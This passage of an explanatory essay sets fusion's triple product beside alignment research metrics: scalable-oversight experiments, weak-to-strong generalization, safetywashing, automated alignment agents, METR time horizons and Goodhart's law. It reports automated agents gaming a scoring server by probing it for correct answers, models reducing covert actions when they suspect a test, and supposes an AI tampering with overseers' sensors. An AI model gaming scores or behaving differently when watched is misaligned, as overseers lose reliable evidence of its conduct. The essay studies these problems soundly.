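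Böhnlein and colleagues calculated the experience rates implied by the industry's cost studies, using 56 sources published between 1975 and 2024. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost in those sources falls from $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant to $6,086 for the tenth, in 2018 dollars, which implies an experience rate of about 20 per cent. With the ETH rates and the same starting cost, the tenth plant would cost between about $9,500 and $11,800 per kilowatt. In one passage, they attribute to the ETH team the range of 8 to 20 per cent that the team disputes. Their 30 per cent rate for laser fusion is much less reliable, because no source estimated the cost of a first laser plant and they assumed it would cost 30 per cent more than a magnetic one.

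Böhnlein and colleagues put the average cost of electricity from a tenth magnetic fusion plant at $115 per megawatt-hour, within the range of today's fission reactors. That may be too low even on the industry's own assumptions, because they left out the cost of replacing components to avoid counting it twice. Replacing the wall in Whyte and colleagues' illustrative case would add about $27 per megawatt-hour, unless the maintenance figures already include part of it. Financing matters even more. Raising the cost of capital in Whyte and colleagues' model from 2 per cent to the 7 per cent that Böhnlein and colleagues use increases the breakeven power from 1.9 to 3.5 megawatts per square metre.

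Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, objected that the ETH researchers do not work in fusion and had contacted nobody who was building anything. He said that his company had already cut the cost of every component, and that Virginians would be paying for fusion power in the 2030s. He has a financial interest in fusion, but he also has cost data that the ETH team lacked. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* reports a different objection from the Princeton physicist Egemen Kolemen, who said that many analysts in 2000 expected solar power to remain expensive, but Chinese mass production made it cheap.

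Solar is a poor precedent for a large tokamak. Factories make panels by the million, so a doubling takes little time, while doubling from 50 fusion plants to 100 would mean 50 more construction projects. Kolemen's point applies better to small machines that a factory could make in series, which several companies are trying to design. Nobody has the data to settle this. The ETH estimate is still the better starting point, because it is at least based on how technologies with similar features have behaved. *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus* (Dering, Wimmers and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that using fusion for energy is not feasible, which the ETH estimate does not support. Several of them also worked on the cost study with Böhnlein, so the two papers are not independent.

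### What the measure was good for

The triple product and its factors did help physicists choose between machines. In the early 1960s most physicists thought the tokamak was too cumbersome to make a good reactor, because it needed enormous magnets and a large current through the plasma. No country outside the Soviet Union built one for about a decade. Physicists changed their minds when the British team confirmed T-3's temperature, and Princeton soon gave up Spitzer's stellarator. The tokamak was so far ahead that they hardly needed a single combined number, and they mostly argued about temperature and confinement time separately.

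Checking all three factors also made it harder to overrate a weak machine. The stray fast particles that misled ZETA's team add little to the density or the confinement time, so measuring all three would have shown how far ZETA was from a reactor.

Designers still rely on Lawson's energy balance. They use it to draw plasma operation contour (POPCON) charts, which show the gain and fusion power a machine would reach under different plasma conditions. They can use these charts to look for the cheapest combination of machine size and heating power that reaches a target. Whyte and colleagues note that the energy balance and the charts both greatly simplify the physics, and that designers keep using them because they are simple and transparent.

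The triple product measures the plasma, and the machine with the best plasma may not make the best power plant. Hirsch had done more than almost anyone to steer American money into tokamaks, but in 1985 he said that the tokamak was probably impractical as a reactor. He considered its complicated geometry a fatal flaw that years of research had not addressed. Many private companies have since bet on other designs. Nobody knows yet whether he was right, because no one has run a tokamak power plant or had to replace its worn-out wall.

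## 2022–2026: how alignment research measures its progress

Alignment researchers cannot yet test their methods on AI systems that surpass their overseers, so since 2022 they have mostly studied stand-ins for that situation. They choose tasks whose answers they know, hide the answers from whoever supervises the AI system, and then use the answers to measure how well the supervisor did.

### People supervising a better-informed model

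In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise an AI model and try to get reliable work out of it without help from experts. The model knows more about the task than the non-experts but does it less reliably than the experts, who mark the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, using a chat assistant that often made mistakes (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that ranges from high-school to professional level. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a benchmark based on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without.

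| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On MMLU, the model's help closed 55 per cent of the gap between the participants' unaided score and the estimated expert score (18.2 of 32.8 points). On QuALITY, it closed 63 per cent.

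Bowman and colleagues took their expert scores from earlier papers, and the MMLU score was a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. They also left out the best participant in each group, because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided, better than the model, and the design required unaided participants to do worse. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but people supervising a system beyond human ability would not get that feedback.

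The confidence figures are more worrying than the accuracy scores. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. Participants sometimes believed plausible but false claims, and they could not have found these errors without the answer key.

### Performance gap recovered

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, which made the experiment cheap to repeat. It has three steps:

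1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it can reach.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the first score and the third that the large model covers with weak supervision:

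performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the large model it trains gets 80 per cent, and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the result is 20/30, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the large model's score.

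A student can beat its teacher here because a large model has already learned much from text, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 model trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about half the gap. When Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewards the strong model for keeping its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80 per cent. No method worked in every setting. Results were particularly poor on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, the setting closest to how companies align their models.

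Calculating the measure's ceiling requires correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have those for tasks that only a superhuman model can do, so the measure can be calculated only for tasks where people don't yet need it. They also name two differences between their experiments and supervising such a model. Today's large models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, which may make it unusually easy to draw human-level answers out of them. Future models may also be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes.

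The value also depends on which two models a researcher pairs. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested image-recognition models and found that the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor dropped further behind the student. A small gap makes the value sensitive to measurement error. With a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling at 62, an error of one point in the student's score changes the value by 0.5. Laboratories can therefore compare values only if they use the same models and task, whereas tokamaks of quite different designs can be compared by their triple products.

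### How much of a safety score is general ability

Many other benchmarks are meant to measure whether a model is honest, ethical or safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely scores on such benchmarks follow a model's general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

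| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long passages (used in oversight experiments) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | BBQ | −0.37 |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) | TAP | −0.43 |
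| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.8. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model and present the result as a safety advance, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

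The Brier score, a common test of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how this can happen inside a formula. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of *c*(1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of answers that turn out right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that assigns 70 per cent confidence to its answers and gets 70 per cent of them right has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.21. If both figures are 95 per cent, the calibration error is still zero but the Brier score is 0.05. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate, since both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with calibration error alone.

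The correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, and today's models might rank differently. A property with a high correlation can still be important, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on something else. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

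The criticism applies less to sandwiching and to the performance gap recovered because, although their tasks mostly measure ability, both hold the models fixed and measure what a method of supervision adds. Ren and colleagues recognize this safeguard but doubt that it will last, because researchers in other areas have dropped such controls once a benchmark became popular.

### Sparse autoencoders

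Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that converts one of these lists into a longer list of mostly zeros, then reconstructs the original from it. Researchers hope each non-zero entry will stand for one recognizable concept.

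Sparse autoencoders are trained to rebuild a model's activations accurately using few entries, and accuracy and sparsity were also the easiest things to report as progress. Neither shows whether the entries mean anything. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore added practical tests, such as whether researchers can use the entries to make a model forget a subject. Another of its tests, as described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), measures how well a simple classifier can identify attributes such as a text's language from only a few entries. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a simple classifier working directly on the activations, and the team gave the method lower priority.

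*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that benchmarks using real language models are too noisy to show which autoencoder designs are better. It uses artificial data instead, in which every concept is known. One type of autoencoder learned to rebuild this data more accurately by exploiting the noise from overlapping concepts, without learning the concepts themselves. Anyone who measured only reconstruction would have recorded an improvement. The artificial data combines concepts in a simple, additive way, which may not be true of real models, so the benchmark is better at ruling designs out than at showing that they work.

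### Automated researchers and the performance gap

If a measure can be computed without human judgement, an AI system can try to improve its score on it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to do this. The copies ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and sent their predictions to a server that scored them by performance gap recovered. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student model had 4 billion.

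Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the tricks, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were still choosing methods by their score on the test data.

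Tests on new tasks give a better idea of what the agents had learned. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the human-tuned methods recovered there. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

So far, the gains on small models have not carried over to production training. When the team tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 on the original task. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report calls it one of the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal from the large model was too weak because they questioned it in only one simple way. That is plausible, but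 they have not tested it.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader target. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, and three to five public benchmarks for each. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a training method closes:

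closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The same improvement closed 0.67 of the gap in the earlier example because the ceiling there was the strong model's best score, 0.9.

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to a method that neglects any one benchmark. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4. This was a sensible precaution, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to new tests.

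According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and none became a reported result.

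The setup of the comparison with people favours the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours, but didn't let them revise an idea after seeing its result. The agents could try again, and their score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for the human proposals.

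Some of the improvement may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their instruction-following test used 200 prompts and could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This experiment is closer to the case alignment researchers care about, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. But the agent was optimizing for the same audit and kept the best of more than 50 attempts, so the 65 per cent score is probably inflated.

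Benchmarks already existed for all these failures. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research has no clear test of success, and that automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

### Audits, and models that recognize a test

The audit in that experiment used Petri, an open-source tool. One AI model, the auditor, receives a description of a failure and invents a scenario that might provoke it. The auditor then talks to the model under test for several turns, and a judge, also an AI model, rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports similar automated audits in the system cards it publishes with its new models.

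An audit can find behaviour that no fixed list of questions covers, but its score depends on the auditor and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both in Chen and colleagues' tests of the small models, so a failure that it couldn't provoke or didn't recognize counted as good behaviour.

A model may also behave better because it notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training models to think about rules against deception before acting. In tests, the training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced the covert behaviour. The two groups could not rule out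 that it explained part of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on the larger models by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of evaluations. That precaution would not catch a model that recognizes a test without saying so in its output. Fusion researchers have misread their instruments, as ZETA's team did, but they never had to worry that a plasma would behave differently because someone was measuring it.

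### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress concerns capability. METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, collects software tasks, times how long skilled people take over them, and records which ones an AI model completes. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the length of the task. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates:

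| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon rose 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months, whereas the triple product doubled every 1.7 years between T-3 and TFTR.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. Depending on which end of that range is right, the horizon has doubled every two to five months since o1. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, which Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure.

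The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks have run out only at the 50 per cent success mark, and that plenty of room remains at 80 or 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

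The tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists, including that a computer can score every task and that few tasks penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that on OpenAI's internal work the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence is valuable because it comes from real use, but it covers only a few months.

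METR has started to use other measures, including the expenditure horizon, which is the budget below which an AI agent achieves the same improvement more cheaply than a person. For a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate relies partly on a benchmark index of easily checked tasks, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's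 research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

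## Whether alignment research needs a measure like the triple product

Alignment researchers have many scores but no agreed way to tell how close they are to building a system that people could trust with work they cannot check. Some want more and better measures, while others think measuring current models draws effort away from the hardest part of the problem.

### The case for measuring

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good benchmarks make a research goal concrete and draw many people to it. Benchmarks also help funders choose between problems. They recommend weighing a problem's importance, how few people already work on it, and its tractability, meaning how much progress more resources would probably bring. They consider a problem more tractable if it has benchmarks and researchers are improving on them. Their running example is anomaly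 detection, in which a monitor flags inputs or behaviour unlike any it has encountered before. They think researchers have better methods for this now because they started early.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, because they do not trust a safety score on its own. Suppose two new models improve equally on an older model's safety score, but only one also gains general ability. Greater ability can make a system safer or more dangerous, so that model may not be an improvement overall. Two years later, Ren and colleagues showed how often safety scores and general ability rise together.

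Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed how it judges its work in the same year that it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses problems it thinks people have to solve for advanced AI to go well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks that it can test on today's models. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. This approach is sensible because, without a task to score, the team could have kept improving sparse autoencoders for years without learning that a simple classifier was better at detecting harmful requests.

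*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* grants that this approach is appealing when time is short, but calls it "quietly broken". The older approach was a bet that understanding neural networks would prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change before inventing them.

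The history of fusion suggests that researchers can use a measure to recognize a discovery they could not have planned, provided the measure covers what the discovery improves. The ASDEX group found the high-confinement mode by accident, and no plan for raising the triple product would have led them to it. But physicists could see its value at once, because the energy confinement time doubled. Nobody knows whether a deep insight into how neural networks work would improve results on today's proxy tasks for alignment.

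### The case against

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He thinks ordinary science might solve alignment given 100 years and unlimited retries. But he argues that people will have to succeed on the "first critical try", without a textbook from the future to tell them which simple methods work. He gives the example of the sigmoid, a function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers adopted a better one.

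Fusion researchers could fail and try again. ZETA's team withdrew its claim, Spitzer's third stellarator fell a hundredfold short of its intended temperature, and TFTR never reached breakeven. Physicists learned something from each failure, and none was catastrophic. If Yudkowsky is right, alignment researchers will not be able to correct their measures after the failure that matters most.

Someone who favours measurement can reply that a lack of retries is a good reason to learn as much as possible beforehand. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept much of Yudkowsky's premise. Because an existential catastrophe is permanent, they argue, no failure rate is low enough to stop at, and developers should keep adding "nines" of reliability. The number of nines is

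*k* = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of success. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time has four. Under their simplified model of catastrophe, each added nine makes the expected lifetime of civilization ten times longer.

More data may not help if the systems change fundamentally. In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, Nate Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become very general while its alignment does not extend as well to new situations. Many of the good properties researchers had established would then break, and scores from before the jump would be measurements of a different sort of system. His prediction is about systems nobody has built, so experiments on current models cannot show whether he is right.

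John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) tells a story about two researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems.

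Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid the hard part. His third researcher, Carol, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, depriving them of the feedback they need to notice and fix the problem. She doesn't know where to begin, so she returns to something easier and later finds a reason it was worth doing.

Wentworth's post assumes that most of the field behaves this way and links to the arguments elsewhere. He also admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he criticizes is a sensible preference for problems on which people can make progress. Another found his description insightful but thought researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at a solution. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical of mathematical approaches,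 arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often "via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably be similar.

That last reply assumes what is in dispute. Trial and error worked for deep learning because researchers could see whether each trick made a model better at its task. They may not be able to see this when the task is to align a system whose work they cannot judge. Plasma physicists also worked on what they could measure, but Lawson had already shown from an energy balance that a reactor needed it, and Bob has no such calculation.

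Wentworth's alternative has a similar gap. He wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and have them work on the core problems in their own community. His evidence that such people make progress is mostly his own impression of them, and a funder would need stronger evidence.

### Four ways a measure fails

Even a good measure can fail once people start trying to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

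*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is the true quality plus random error, picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky error too. Suppose methods differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds an independent error of the same size. A method that scores 4 points above average will, on average, be only 2 points better. This happens with every imperfect measure, but a researcher who knows the size of the error can allow for it, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart as seemingly the easiest to overcome. The score of Chen and colleagues' agents needed such an allowance because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

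*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push a measure so far that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. The triple product failed this way at NIF, where alpha heating made the fuel hotter but also shortened the burn. *Embedded Agency* calls this form especially scary, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Soares's sharp left turn would be an extreme case.

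*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the average, but the students learn nothing more. Teaching general test-taking skills is a milder case. Students may do better on two tests, but their score on one becomes a poorer guide to their score on the other. Training a model on a benchmark's own questions is close to altering the grades.

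*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story, which they present as only supposedly true, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Wen and colleagues' agents, which extracted correct answers from the scoring server, were much like the cobra breeders, since their instructions rewarded the score rather than the understanding behind it.

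Fusion researchers have met the first three forms, or something close to them, and a few companies have chosen flattering definitions, but the plasma itself has no goals. Alignment researchers have to expect all four forms, and the fourth can come from the system they are measuring.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when such gaps are frequent.

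With the earlier numbers, suppose one method in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test that adds 10 points to its score. A method that scores 4 almost certainly didn't use the flaw, so its expected quality is still 2. A method that scores 10 almost certainly did, so its expected quality is 0, the average. Picking the method with the top score is now worse than picking one with a moderately good score. Measuring typical methods better would not solve this, because a search for high scores is most likely to find the rare methods that exploit the flaw.

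Researchers usually respond by studying the failure on a simplified model. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) asks which models they could use to learn anything about Goodhart's law at the level of human extinction. It reviews earlier work on the law and finds none that directly addresses that question.

### How medicine checks a substitute

Doctors have the same difficulty when a treatment aims to prevent deaths that may be years away. They often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains why blood pressure is an accepted one. Lowering it gives patients no immediate benefit, but trials have repeatedly shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. A company testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

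Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do. Correlation with the outcome is not enough. A test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. His main condition is

*λ*(*t*; *S*, *x*) = *λ*(*t*; *S*)

where *λ* is the death rate at time *t*, *S* is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then, and *x* is the treatment. Once doctors know the surrogate record, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict death to some extent, or the condition would be worthless.

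In Prentice's example, researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to meet two conflicting requirements. It would have to be broad enough that the cancers outside it carried almost no risk of death, and narrow enough that women with an advanced diagnosis faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

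A surrogate that works for one kind of treatment can fail for another. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good substitute for heart disease when doctors compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, an alignment score might fairly rank two ways of choosing training examples, but mislead once somebody trains a model directly to improve the score.

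The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who have these beats frequently are more likely to die suddenly, so the drugs looked likely to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients had their extra beats suppressed by one of three drugs. The investigators then randomly gave these patients either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

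The extra beats did signal danger, and the drugs did suppress them. In Prentice's terms, the drugs must also have affected survival in a way that the surrogate did not capture. The investigators could not explain how. Researchers who train a model to stop a measured misbehaviour run a similar risk, because the training may also change something they don't measure, such as how readily the model recognizes a test.

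Surrogates can also miss a real benefit. Ellenberg describes a treatment for a rare immune disease that protected patients well against serious infections but left the laboratory markers unchanged. An alignment method could likewise be valuable without improving any benchmark.

Later statisticians found Prentice's condition too demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since the surrogate has to account for the whole effect of a treatment. The FDA, the American drug regulator, uses a looser scheme that sorts surrogates into candidate, reasonably likely and validated ones. Under that scheme, most alignment scores would be candidates.

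All these methods of checking need data on the true outcome. The CAST investigators discovered their mistake because they could count deaths. Alignment researchers can similarly check whether today's models that scored well in tests caused fewer problems in use. They cannot yet do this for systems that surpass their overseers, and even when they can, they may not notice all the problems those systems cause.

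### Fusion and alignment compared on five points

An alignment measure could not easily earn the trust that physicists place in the triple product. The table compares the alignment measures already described with the fusion record. This comparison does not come from a published source.

| | Triple product | Alignment scores |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold from theory | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV s per cubic metre for ignition in an ideal D–T plasma | None; a perfect score is only the top of the scale |
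| A known range of validity | Roughly 10 to 20 keV in magnetic fusion | Scores vary with the task and the models; nobody knows how they behave beyond human ability |
| A list of the other requirements | Tritium, wall life, pulse length, efficiency and cost, many with numbers | Partial lists, mostly without numbers |
| Independent measurement | Outsiders can bring their own instruments, as the British did to T-3 | Developers run many of the tests themselves, often with their own models as judges |
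| An object that does not react to the test | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The most important thing alignment research lacks is a threshold. Lawson could calculate one for fusion because energy balance and reaction rates apply equally to a machine nobody has built. No comparable law connects how a small model behaves on an exam question to how a far more capable system behaves when running a company's computers.

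Statistics can supply a kind of threshold. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without failing, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, which means it is at least 99.9 per cent reliable, or "three nines". Each additional nine takes ten times as many tests. The calculation is sound only if the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use.

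Unlike a fusion plasma, an AI system might react to being tested, which would undermine that calculation. Suppose it recognizes 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in them. Then only the other 300 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being watched, and they can show at most that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, even passing a million tests would not show that it behaves well outside them.

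The list of other requirements is easier to improve. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas:

- robustness to attacks and unusual situations
- monitoring for hazards
- alignment of the model itself
- the safety of the wider system, including the organization that runs it

They write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. Whyte and colleagues' model of a fusion plant also leaves things out, but its inputs have units, so an engineer can work out which one makes a design unprofitable. Nobody can yet say how much monitoring would have to improve to make up for a less well-aligned model.

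Independent measurement is the only one of the five that developers could largely provide now, without any scientific advance. They would have to give outsiders access to their models and let those outsiders publish the evidence. Developers do not always allow this. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's report on the company before it was published.

### From a test score to a system in use

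Fusion researchers avoid some confusion by stating which losses a gain includes. Performance gap recovered needs the same care because, like fuel gain, it is a ratio taken at an early stage. A strong model with a ceiling of 90 per cent accuracy will still get one answer in ten wrong even when it recovers the whole gap. The measure shows how well a training method uses the strong model's ability, but not whether the trained model is reliable enough to depend on.

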